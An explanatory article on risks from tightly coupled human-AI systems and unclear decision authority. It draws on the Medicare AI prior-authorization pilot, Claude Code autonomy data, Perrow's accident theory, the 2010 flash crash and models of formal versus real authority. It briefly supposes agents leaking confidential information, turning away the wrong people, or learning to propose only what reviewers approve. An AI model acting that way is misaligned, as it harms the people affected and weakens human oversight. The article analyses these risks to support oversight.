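# Risks from tightly coupled human-AI operation and unclear decision authority

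## People and AI systems acting together

A joint human-AI system consists of one or more people and one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems that together produce an outcome neither produces alone. Examples include a radiologist reading scans that software has already marked up, and a programmer who sets an AI to work on a large program and checks on it occasionally. Engineers and psychologists have studied such arrangements since at least the 1970s, at first in undersea vehicles, process plants and cockpits. When a joint system does harm, it can be hard to tell which part went wrong, and tight coupling and unclear decision authority make it harder. Tight coupling is a link between parts so direct and fast that a fault in one affects the others before anyone can step in. The sociologist Charles Perrow made it one half of a theory of accidents. Decision authority is unclear when nobody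 can say with confidence who had the power to decide what happened.

On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot in six states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). CMS runs Medicare, the US public health insurance that mainly serves people aged 65 and over. Under the pilot, doctors who want to be sure Medicare will pay for certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, must request approval first. Private companies assess these requests with the help of AI. CMS had reason to examine these bills more closely because average spending per service on skin substitutes, one of the covered treatments, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, CMS says that AI does not make the final decision against payment because, as a safeguard,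 any recommendation not to pay must come from a licensed clinician.

*New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy newsletter that opposes the pilot, describes a Vietnam veteran in Washington state whose back pain left him unable to walk. His clinic prescribed a steroid injection, one of the companies refused it three weeks later, and approval took another four weeks. If the company followed the rules, a clinician made the refusal and had formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision. The clinician's effective authority, or actual influence on the outcome, depends on what the software showed them and how often clinicians in that job disagree with it. Critics whose case appears in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* think clinicians seldom disagree, because of heavy workloads and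 automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Time is also short, as CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives the companies 72 hours to answer a request that arrives through their own portals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records on the pilot but reports that little is known about the systems the companies use.

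### Tools, machines acting alone, and joint systems

In the Medicare pilot, as CMS describes it, the software and the clinician produce a refusal together. The software has no authority to refuse payment, and the clinician might have paid if they had reviewed the file alone. Two simpler cases show the difference. A clinician who totals a bill on a calculator is using a tool. The clinician chooses the sum, and nobody blames the calculator if the total ends up in the wrong box. A program that scores each request, rejects the low scorers and posts the letters without human review is an AI acting alone for as long as it runs.

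Even in the simpler cases, people and machines both shape the outcome. People wrote the scoring program and can switch it off. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cited earlier engineers who had noticed that even highly automated electric power networks need people to supervise, maintain and improve them. A tool can also limit its user's choices, as when a form's menu has no entry for the patient's actual condition. The difference is therefore one of degree, and it depends more on how a program is used than on the program itself. The same program could serve as a tool in one office and run unattended in the next. A fair test is whether the machine supplies a judgement that the person would otherwise have had to make, and whether the person could still have brought about a different result.

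A human "in the loop" must approve each action, a human "on the loop" can watch the system and stop it, and a human "out of the loop" takes no part once the system is running. These terms are familiar from debates about autonomous weapons, but they apply to any automation, and usage varies. *Beyond Levels of Automation*, a conference paper on cooperative systems, uses "in the loop" to mean actively controlling the system, which demands much more of a person than approving its proposals. The Medicare clinician is in the loop by the looser definition, but it is doubtful that they meet the stricter one.

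### Levels and functions of automation

Three positions are too few to describe most real systems, and researchers had a finer scale decades ago. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. The report examines how a person at the surface could operate a mechanical arm on a submerged vehicle, and how much of the job to give to a computer. At MIT, a student in the field was building an arm that could learn a routine for taking a nut off a bolt, then carry it out when the operator pressed one button.

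| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
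| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program calls for a report |
| 10 | The computer settles whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it |

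The step from level five to level six probably needs the most attention, because a person who does nothing then allows the action instead of preventing it. This is also roughly where a human in the loop becomes a human on the loop. From level seven upward, the person learns of an action only afterwards, if at all.

A single level of automation cannot fully describe a system that does some parts of a job and leaves others to people. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A system can be highly automated in the first three and leave the fourth entirely to a person. They also warned designers that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

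Suppose a clinic sends in sixty pages of notes with a request for an injection, and payment depends on evidence that the patient has already tried something else. Software picks out the passages that look relevant, finds no such evidence and recommends refusal. A reviewing clinician reads a half-page summary and clicks to refuse, so a person has taken the final step. But suppose the evidence was on page 41, in a scanned letter that the software misread. The summary would not reveal the mistake, and the clinician could catch it only by going back to the sixty pages and repeating the work that the software was there to save. A clinician who never does this is only signing off on the software's recommendations. Most will recheck some files, and the share they recheck is better evidence of who decides than the rule requiring their approval.

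Rechecking all the source material behind an AI's summary adds work and can make performance worse. Bainbridge described an experiment in which operators did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. The summary can also be more reliable than a person's own reading, since software may well find a letter on page 41 that a tired reader would have missed.

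Bainbridge argued more broadly, drawing on process plants, that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which consists of rare, difficult interventions. Automation also takes away the daily practice that would prepare people for them. Manual skills and knowledge of how the plant behaves both fade without use, and an operator who must suddenly take over has had no time to build up a picture of the plant's present state. After about half an hour, even a motivated person cannot keep effective attention on a display where almost nothing happens. If the computer runs the process because human judgement is not good enough, the person who must rule on its decisions has "an impossible task". The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the most spending on that person's training. Also in 1983, the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human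 Factors* described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### AI agents

The Medicare clinician gets one recommendation at a time. AI agents, which spread quickly in 2025 and 2026, above all in programming, instead use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. Definitions differ, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, uses a broad one. It counts any AI system equipped with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents.

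Much of the usage data comes from one company, Anthropic, and covers one product, its coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that each user instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. An AI classifier also listed the meaningful decisions in every session and assigned each one to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and about 20% of those on how to do it. The exact shares depend on what the classifier counted as a decision, but Claude's share differed sharply between the two functions, which is the kind of difference Parasuraman and colleagues' scheme would lead you to look for.

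Claude Code used to ask permission before each action by default, which is level five on the ladder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses those prompts. When prompted, users approve 97% of the requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, and the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. People seem to scrutinize whole plans more than individual steps. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. An automated check now reviews each action, and requests for manual approval return only if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This moves the user up to about level seven for most actions, though the user can still stop Claude.

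It is debatable whether users have given up control or changed how they exercise it. In Anthropic's earlier data, new users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction. But 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and an agent that does more per turn also gives users more occasions to interrupt.

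In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) doubt that the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are adequate for agents, because both assume that a system presents points at which somebody can intervene. Their example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour, drafting replies, booking meetings and declining requests. If she approves each item, she might as well have no agent. If she reviews the general pattern once a month, she will learn too late that it has been turning away the wrong people, or revealing confidential information through sentences that each seem harmless. They draw on Sheridan's later division of a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Because agents make monitoring impractical, they would put more of the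 effort into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. The person would write down rules, values and conditions for calling a human, let the agent work, then inspect the logs and revise. They mean this to complement live intervention, which the written conditions would trigger.

Such a remedy relies heavily on people's ability to state in advance what they want. This is one of the two problems that joint systems raise, because a system can carry out a stated goal and deliver something its owner never intended. The Medicare pilot shows that this can happen without an agent. CMS wanted less waste, but the companies' pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim", according to government auditors' findings reported by the Newsweek journalist Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Refusing a necessary injection therefore counts the same as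 refusing a wasteful one, unless the patient appeals and wins, in which case the company loses its payment for the case. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the pilot states relative to the rest of the country, and the other covered services by 19.5%, according to a study summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Co-author Hannah Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care had been wasteful or necessary. There is some cause for worry, because Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, found widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm, in records that EFF obtained.

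The other problem is that it may be unclear who made a decision. A patient who asks why Medicare refused an injection can hear from the company that a clinician decided, and from the clinician that the file, as the software presented it, left little choice. An investigator with enough access could probably still reconstruct how that refusal happened. This is harder when an agent has taken a hundred steps after a single instruction, because the person who gave the instruction may never have learned that there was a decision to make.

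## Tight coupling: when errors spread faster than people can step in

A person who is told about every step an agent takes may still learn of a mistake too late to act, depending on how fast the mistake spreads from one part of the system to the others. The usual starting point for studying this problem is Charles Perrow's work on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where much of the reactor core melted. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Though such accidents may be rare, he called them "normal" because they follow from the system's structure.

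Perrow classified systems by interactive complexity and coupling. Interactions are linear when parts affect one another in an expected order, as on an assembly line. They are complex when parts share components or feed back into each other, and when operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. Coupling is tight when a process can't wait, its steps have a fixed order, and there is little spare time, staff or equipment. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) gives examples of each combination.

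| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Operators of a nuclear plant can face a failure they don't understand, with no easy substitute for what failed and no time to wait. A failing dam may be impossible to save, but the people running it will understand what has gone wrong. A university is full of surprises, but if a lecturer doesn't turn up, someone else can teach the class or it can wait a week.

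Four things failed at Three Mile Island, and none of them explains the accident alone. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of these failures by itself. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators responded as they had been trained to, which made matters worse. About two hours in, someone who had just arrived worked out what was happening. Otherwise the whole core might have melted.

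Combining tight coupling with complexity also makes it hard to settle who should decide. Tight coupling favours central control, because events move quickly and only people at the top can see the whole system, but complexity favours control by the operators on the spot, who are the only ones likely to make sense of an unusual mix of small faults. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both, and found that managers of risky systems usually favoured central control. The person with formal authority at the critical moment may therefore not be the one who understands the problem.

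### How much time a person needs

A person can prevent harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The time to harm runs from the error to the point at which nobody can undo the damage. People can intervene in time only if they notice the error, decide what to do and act within that period. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, name four factors that make timely intervention likely, and these fit the condition fairly well. The delay between an AI's output and its effect corresponds to the time to harm. How much of the system people can see, and how often and how closely they look, determine how soon they notice an error. Their ability to correct a fault determines how long they take to act. None of the four factors covers deciding, although it may be the slowest step when the AI's reasoning is hard to follow.

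Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to set prices, and each new price goes live ten minutes after the agent enters it. A supervisor reads the agent's log every four minutes. If the agent misplaces a decimal point, she sees the error within four minutes, then takes three minutes to find out what the item should cost and one to restore the old price. She therefore fixes the error within eight minutes, at least two minutes before the wrong price would go live.

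If she instead supervises twenty agents, each with a log that takes a minute to read, a full round takes twenty minutes, and an error can go unseen for that long. She still needs four minutes to decide and act, so the worst case rises to 24 minutes. To act in time, she has to spot the error within six minutes, and her chance of reaching the right log that soon is 6 in 20, or 30%. Her judgement is as good as before, but she reaches seven errors in ten too late. The most agents she can cover with certainty is five.

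Even this assumes that the errors come one at a time. If all twenty agents run on the same model, they might misread the same supplier's file at the same moment. She needs five minutes per agent to read the log, decide and act, so she corrects the first price in time and the second just as it goes live, and the other eighteen go out wrong. She would do better to stop every agent as soon as she saw the first mistake, but she would need a button that does that and the willingness to halt nineteen agents that, for all she knew, were working properly.

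The example also assumes that she catches every error she looks at, which is optimistic given Bainbridge's warning about how soon attention fades.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets had this problem before AI agents did. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate trading in futures and shares.

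The market was already nervous that day, with fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company's selling program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

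High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, were among the first buyers. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the falling futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall from futures to shares. The fund's program sold faster as trading in the futures market increased, but heavy trading does not always mean there are many willing buyers. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the market's short-term intermediaries, including high-frequency traders, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them over four days. They must have resold most of what they bought, and every resale added to the volume that set the pace of the fund's program.

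By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' standing orders for the E-mini had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. Mary Schapiro, then chairman of the SEC, told the Senate Banking Committee (2010) that the Dow Jones index dropped 573 points in the five minutes to 2:47, to 9.16% below the previous day's close. The fall was too small to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker, an automatic halt to trading.

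The futures exchange had a different safeguard, and it worked. At 2:45:28 its software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then climbed, and by 3:08 they were almost back to their level before the drop. The software pauses trading when a chain of automatic orders is about to push the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. The market then reopens with an auction like the one that starts each day.

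The pause at 2:45:28 was automatic. People had decided in advance how far the market could fall before trading paused and how long the pause would last. Five seconds is probably too short for anyone to grasp what is happening in a collapsing market, but it is long enough for buyers' orders to build up again. Someone at the fund company had thirteen minutes to stop the selling program, more than the supervisor in the shop had, but they would first have had to realise that their own order was helping to drag down the whole market.

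We can't be sure that the pause caused the recovery, since there was only one crash and no comparison without a pause. The timing suggests that it did, because more than half of the fund's order was still unsold when prices turned, so the selling had not simply run out. But the pause covered only the futures market, and the trouble in individual shares continued. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from ordinary investors' stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a price falls to a certain level. These were also decisions that people had made in advance, and they made the crash worse.

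Not everyone accepts the official account. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the market-data company Nanex argues that the fund never sent orders that would trade immediately against waiting bids, while other researchers found that half of its orders were of that type. Kirilenko and colleagues' own main finding is that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. If so, the crash fits Perrow's picture quite well, since parts that behaved as usual combined to produce something nobody intended.

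### What AI adds

The fund's program followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence, so investigators could later explain what it had done and why. AI agents make things harder in several ways.

Speed is the most obvious factor. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that an assembly line has at least a few seconds between steps, and an operator can see a fault coming. In automated trading, operators don't have those seconds and can't see the fault coming. Agents are bringing similar conditions to work that used to go only as fast as people could type. An agent that misunderstands an instruction might send three thousand wrong letters in a morning, where a clerk might send three.

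Perrow counted "common-mode connections", where several parts depend on the same component, among the marks of a complex system. When thousands of organisations use the same few AI models, those models are such components. Even separately trained models may fail in similar ways. Williams and Yampolskiy describe research which found that image classifiers rely partly on patterns invisible to people, and that these patterns recur across collections of images. Using one model to check another's work may therefore add less safety than it seems to.

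Opaque reasoning is more a problem of complexity than of coupling, but it slows decisions, and an explanation doesn't always help. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges that disagreed added to the confusion. Williams and Yampolskiy argue by analogy that an AI is easier to fix if it reports only that something has gone wrong than if it gives a misleading reason.

One system's output increasingly serves as another's input. In an early, harmless case, bots that edited Wikipedia repeatedly undid each other's changes. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) concludes from earlier research that errors can grow as they pass from agent to agent, and that people then struggle to detect them or trace them to a source. A person in charge of many agents also receives more plausible drafts and options than anyone can check. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling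 for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies Perrow's theory directly and warns that small failures can interact to catastrophic effect even when each component appears to be working as intended.

Both works make a reasonable case that this can happen, but neither measures how often it does. The best-documented cascade is still the one in the futures market, and the programs involved were much simpler than today's agents. Williams and Yampolskiy found malicious intent in only 8 of the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures, which gives some support to the accident perspective.

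### Does the theory hold up?

Perrow's theory is hard to test. He wrote that in the purest case of a system accident, no designer, manager or operator did anything seriously wrong. The flash crash might not qualify, since a sell order that ignored price looks like a serious mistake. Several of the most famous disasters that followed the book don't qualify either. Perrow considered the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the Exxon Valdez oil spill avoidable results of large errors. The theory therefore covers fewer accidents than its reputation suggests. If any accident that doesn't fit can be put in another category, it is also hard to say what would count against the theory.

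The word "inevitable" has a similar weakness. Almost any system will fail given unlimited time, so the claim means little without a time scale. Williams and Yampolskiy cite Shrivastava and colleagues, who call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes" if the wait is likely to exceed the system's working life. The axes have no units either. Williams and Yampolskiy sort coupling into loose, medium and tight because they consider finer grades arbitrary, but they propose a five-point scale in the same paper. They also accept that a process can look complex to a novice and linear to someone experienced.

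The main challenge came from researchers who studied organisations that do dangerous work for years with very few disasters, such as air traffic control and the crews of US aircraft carriers. High reliability theory attributes their record to constant training, learning from small errors and a culture that puts safety first. Its answer to Perrow's dilemma about authority is that leaders set goals and standards centrally, and the people on the spot, who share those goals, make the decisions.

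Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that these organisations are counterexamples. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, by dividing the sky into sectors with limited contact between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere, yet their landing accident rate is still relatively high. At least for air traffic control, I don't think this argument is just another way of shielding Perrow's theory by declaring every safe system loosely coupled, because anyone can check the sectors and distances without knowing the safety record.

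Dulac and colleagues are just as critical of Perrow. He concluded that the most dangerous systems should not exist because every added safeguard makes them more complex. They reply that it is mainly redundancy, meaning backups and duplicate devices, that adds complexity. Redundancy can go wrong. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts, all of which reduce complexity.

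In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan compared normal accident theory and high reliability theory using the US nuclear weapons system, which had gone decades without an accidental detonation. That record seemed to support high reliability theory, but Sagan examined the accidents and near misses behind it and found ineffective training, lessons that people failed to learn or learned wrongly, and safety losing out to the interests of rival groups. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* reports that Sagan found high reliability theory wanting, though Perrow had a stake in the result. A defender of high reliability theory could reply that none of the near misses became a disaster. Perrow attributed much of that kind of record to luck, because a catastrophe needs many conditions to coincide. He cited a US government count of 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as catastrophic as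 Bhopal, where thousands died, if the other necessary conditions had been present.

The two schools may be describing the same organisation at different times. Williams and Yampolskiy, following Shrivastava and colleagues, suggest that a well-run system starts out as the high reliability researchers describe. Its good record then makes people complacent, and daily practice drifts away from the written procedure. When an emergency suddenly demands close coordination, people are no longer ready for it, and Perrow's kind of accident follows. The same drift could happen in an office where staff must review an AI's work and the AI is nearly always right.

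### Loosening the links

For a designer, whether a particular link could be looser matters more than whether accidents are inevitable. In the shop with twenty agents, the simplest fix is to delay price changes. If prices went live after thirty minutes instead of ten, the supervisor's worst case of 24 minutes would be fast enough, provided the errors came one at a time. To help with simultaneous errors, the software could hold back any price that changed by more than, say, 30% until she approved it. If the shop could also cancel mispriced orders within a day, the time to harm would stretch from minutes to a day. Williams and Yampolskiy give a simpler example of making an action reversible, which is to include the junk folder in email searches so that a message filtered out by mistake is not lost.

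Circuit breakers combine a limit with a delay. Claude Code's auto mode has a small one: it goes back to asking for manual approval once the automated check has blocked enough actions. Whoever sets such a threshold has decision authority over events they will never see, and their role may be easy to overlook afterward.

Williams and Yampolskiy also recommend keeping a backup that does not use AI wherever people can't easily correct an AI or take it offline. A human reviewer is a kind of backup too, and Sagan's later work on redundancy suggests that backups can make people careless, because each person assumes someone else will catch the mistake. Backups can also tempt managers to run the whole system faster.

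Looser coupling takes more money and time, which is usually why the coupling was tight to begin with. Perrow mentions Canadian reactors that were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but much less efficient. Delay can also do harm, as it did to the veteran in Washington state who waited weeks for his injection.

Limits also depend on someone correctly predicting what could go wrong. When Williams and Yampolskiy tried their method on a robot vacuum cleaner, they estimated that it could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage. They later added a footnote saying that a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free them.

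## Who decides when a person signs and a machine recommends

Looser coupling gives a person time to step in, but that time only helps if their judgement can change the outcome. Formal authority, the recognised right to decide, is usually easy to identify from a rule, a contract or a job title. A party's effective authority over a batch of decisions is the share of cases in which the outcome would change if that party judged the case the other way and everything else stayed the same. Two parties' shares can add up to more than 100%, because some outcomes depend on both parties' judgements.

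### Why a superior approves what she hasn't checked

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how one person can have formal authority over a decision while another has "real authority", meaning effective control over it. For example, top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

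In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. The candidate projects look identical until somebody investigates, and some are so bad that neither person would pick one blindly. The superior learns what every project would bring with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. Suppose she is busy and he is diligent, so that E = 0.1 and e = 0.95:

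| Who decides | Probability | With E = 0.1 and e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The superior | E | 0.1 |
| The subordinate | (1 − E)e | 0.855 |
| Nobody, since neither is informed | (1 − E)(1 − e) | 0.045 |

She has formal authority over every project but makes the real choice in one case out of ten. Approving his proposals when she hasn't investigated need not be negligent. Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her and his favourite is worth 80 to her on average. If she approves his proposals in those cases, she can expect 0.1 × 100 + 0.855 × 80 = 78.4, before counting her own effort. If she refused everything she hadn't investigated herself, she could expect 10.

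Each person also chooses how much to find out. The superior investigates less when the subordinate is well informed and his interests are close to hers, and he investigates less when she is likely to overrule him. Overload and urgency both shift real authority to him. If the matter is urgent and she trusts him enough, she approves without checking. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best-run organisation is always somewhat overloaded, because a superior who is too busy to interfere gives her staff a reason to show initiative.

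### Where an AI differs from a subordinate

The subordinate in the model admits when he knows nothing, because an uninformed proposal could end badly for him too. His proposal is therefore evidence that he has looked into the matter. An AI has no such stake, and many systems produce a recommendation for every file, including the ones they have misread. With such a system, the 4.5% of cases in which nobody knows anything would end in an approved guess instead of no action. Designers can build a system that abstains when it is unsure, but the superior then relies on whoever set the threshold.

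*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an organisation with both an employee and an AI. The AI finds the answer with some probability and without effort, while the employee has to work for it. In the simplest version, an employee who has the final say becomes informed with probability 1 − βE, where E is how often the AI finds the answer and β is how much the employee benefits from the AI's choice, as a share of the benefit from their own preferred choice. If β is 0.8 and the AI finds the answer half the time, the employee is informed 60% of the time. If the AI improves to 90%, the employee's figure falls to 28%, compared with 10% if the AI had the final say. In this model, having the final say makes the employee work harder, but their effort still falls as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues conclude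 that an organisation can sometimes do better with a less reliable AI than the best one available. These results are theoretical and don't show how people behave in experiments.

They also assume that an AI that finds the answer will recommend what the organisation wants. That is doubtful when an outside company with its own interests supplies the system, as in the Medicare pilot, where refusals increase the companies' pay. The superior may not know how far the proposals differ from what she would want. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on Aghion and Tirole to argue that a system can gain real authority just by choosing which options managers see and how it presents the trade-offs, even if the managers still sign everything.

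### A claims officer who signs 200 recommendations a day

Suppose a claims officer at an insurance company signs 200 AI recommendations a day, 10 of them wrong. A proper check takes fifteen minutes, so checking all 200 would take fifty hours. The officer checks 20 and skims the rest. On average, one of the 10 errors is among the 20 checked files, and the officer catches 80% of the errors in those. The officer therefore corrects an average of 0.8 errors a day and signs the other 9.2.

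The officer's effective authority is 10%, because the officer made a judgement that could have gone the other way only on the 20 checked files. The software's is about 92%, because the opposite recommendation would have changed the outcome on all 180 unchecked files and on about 4 of the checked ones, where the officer would have missed a wrong recommendation and signed it.

Other people influence the results more than the officer does. If the insurer hired a second officer and split the files between the two, they would correct 1.6 of the software's 10 daily errors and sign the other 8.4. If instead an engineer, whose name appears on none of the claims, reduced the errors to 8 a day, the one officer would sign about 7.4 of them.

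An inspector who wanted to know whether the officer was really reviewing might ask how often they overrule the software. The answer is 0.8 times in 200, or 0.4%. That figure is the product of three others:

override rate = share of recommendations that are wrong × share checked × share of errors caught

A low override rate can therefore mean good software or a reviewer who rarely looks. A second insurer might have software that makes one error in 200 files and enough staff to check every file properly. At a third, the software might make 10 errors in 200 files, while the officer reads no files and overturns ten a day at random to look attentive.

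| | First insurer | Second insurer | Third insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations a day | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Files checked | 20 | 200 | 0 |
| Override rate | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions a day | 9.2 | 0.2 | 19 |

The first two insurers have the same override rate, though one makes 46 times as many wrong decisions as the other. The third has the highest override rate and the worst results, because a random reversal usually turns a correct recommendation into a mistake.

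*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software built and tested with AI, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. This would expose the first officer, who overrules 0.4% of recommendations when 5% are wrong, but not the third officer, whose override rate matches the error rate exactly. The paper's other proposal, planting known errors among the files, works better. The first officer would catch 8% of them, the second insurer's staff 80%, and the third officer 5%. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes also examining the time spent on each review and the reasons for rejections, and reading individual cases closely. Aghion and Tirole noticed that subordinates stop proposing what they expect a superior to reject, which is another flaw in counting how often she overrules them. A system trained on past approvals could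 learn to do the same, and the override rate would fall even though the reviewer was no less strict.

There is also a mathematical measure of the person's share. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define it as

H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the outcome, Y is the machine's recommendation and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula compares how uncertain an observer would still be about the outcome after seeing the recommendation with how uncertain they were before. If the recommendation always settles the matter, the person's share is 0. If it reveals nothing about the outcome, the share is 1.

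Douer and Meyer estimated how much a person contributes to decisions in a simulated system that separates targets from other objects, where the person always has the final word. The person's share fell below 20% once the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling the two apart, and was close to zero at three times as good. The result was the same whether the person had to approve each action or only had the chance to stop it, though the model ignores time pressure. The model assumes a perfectly rational reviewer who knows how good the machine is and has independent information, so even an ideal reviewer can contribute almost nothing.

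If each insurer's software recommends refusal in half of the files, this measure is about 4% for both the first and second insurers. It shows how much human review changes outcomes on average, but not whether anyone examined the files.

### What the design lets a person do

Human review depends on what reviewers can change as well as whether they look. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) analyses this using oracle machines, a concept from computability theory, the study of which problems a machine can solve in principle. An oracle machine is a program that can pause and put a question to an outside source. In the paper, that source is a person whose answers designers can't predict, since otherwise they would have programmed them in. The paper calls a question a real query if different answers leave the machine with different sets of possible results. Stopping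 the machine doesn't count as a result.

Their classification depends on how many real queries there are, and they illustrate it with a route planner for a driver.

| Arrangement | Real queries | Route planner | Term in computability theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, and the person can only stop the machine | Shows one route, which the driver takes or ignores | Total function |
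| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the result | Shows several routes, and the driver picks one | Many-one reduction |
| Involved interaction | Several, with no limit set in advance | Asks when the driver must arrive, what they are carrying and so on, and may end up suggesting the train | Turing reduction |

Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, because every real query reveals something about what the machine is doing and lets the person correct its course. They also warn that a long exchange makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused an error, and that it can look more substantial than it is if none of the answers changes much.

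The classification describes what a design allows, which may differ from what people do with it. The claims officer formally performs an endpoint action, since the officer can choose to pay or refuse. But on the 180 skimmed files, the officer did less than trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues describe the same gap at banks that relied so heavily on scores from the German credit agency SCHUFA that the EU's top court treated the scoring itself as an automated decision. The theory also leaves out human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of about a million options, but nobody could use the list.

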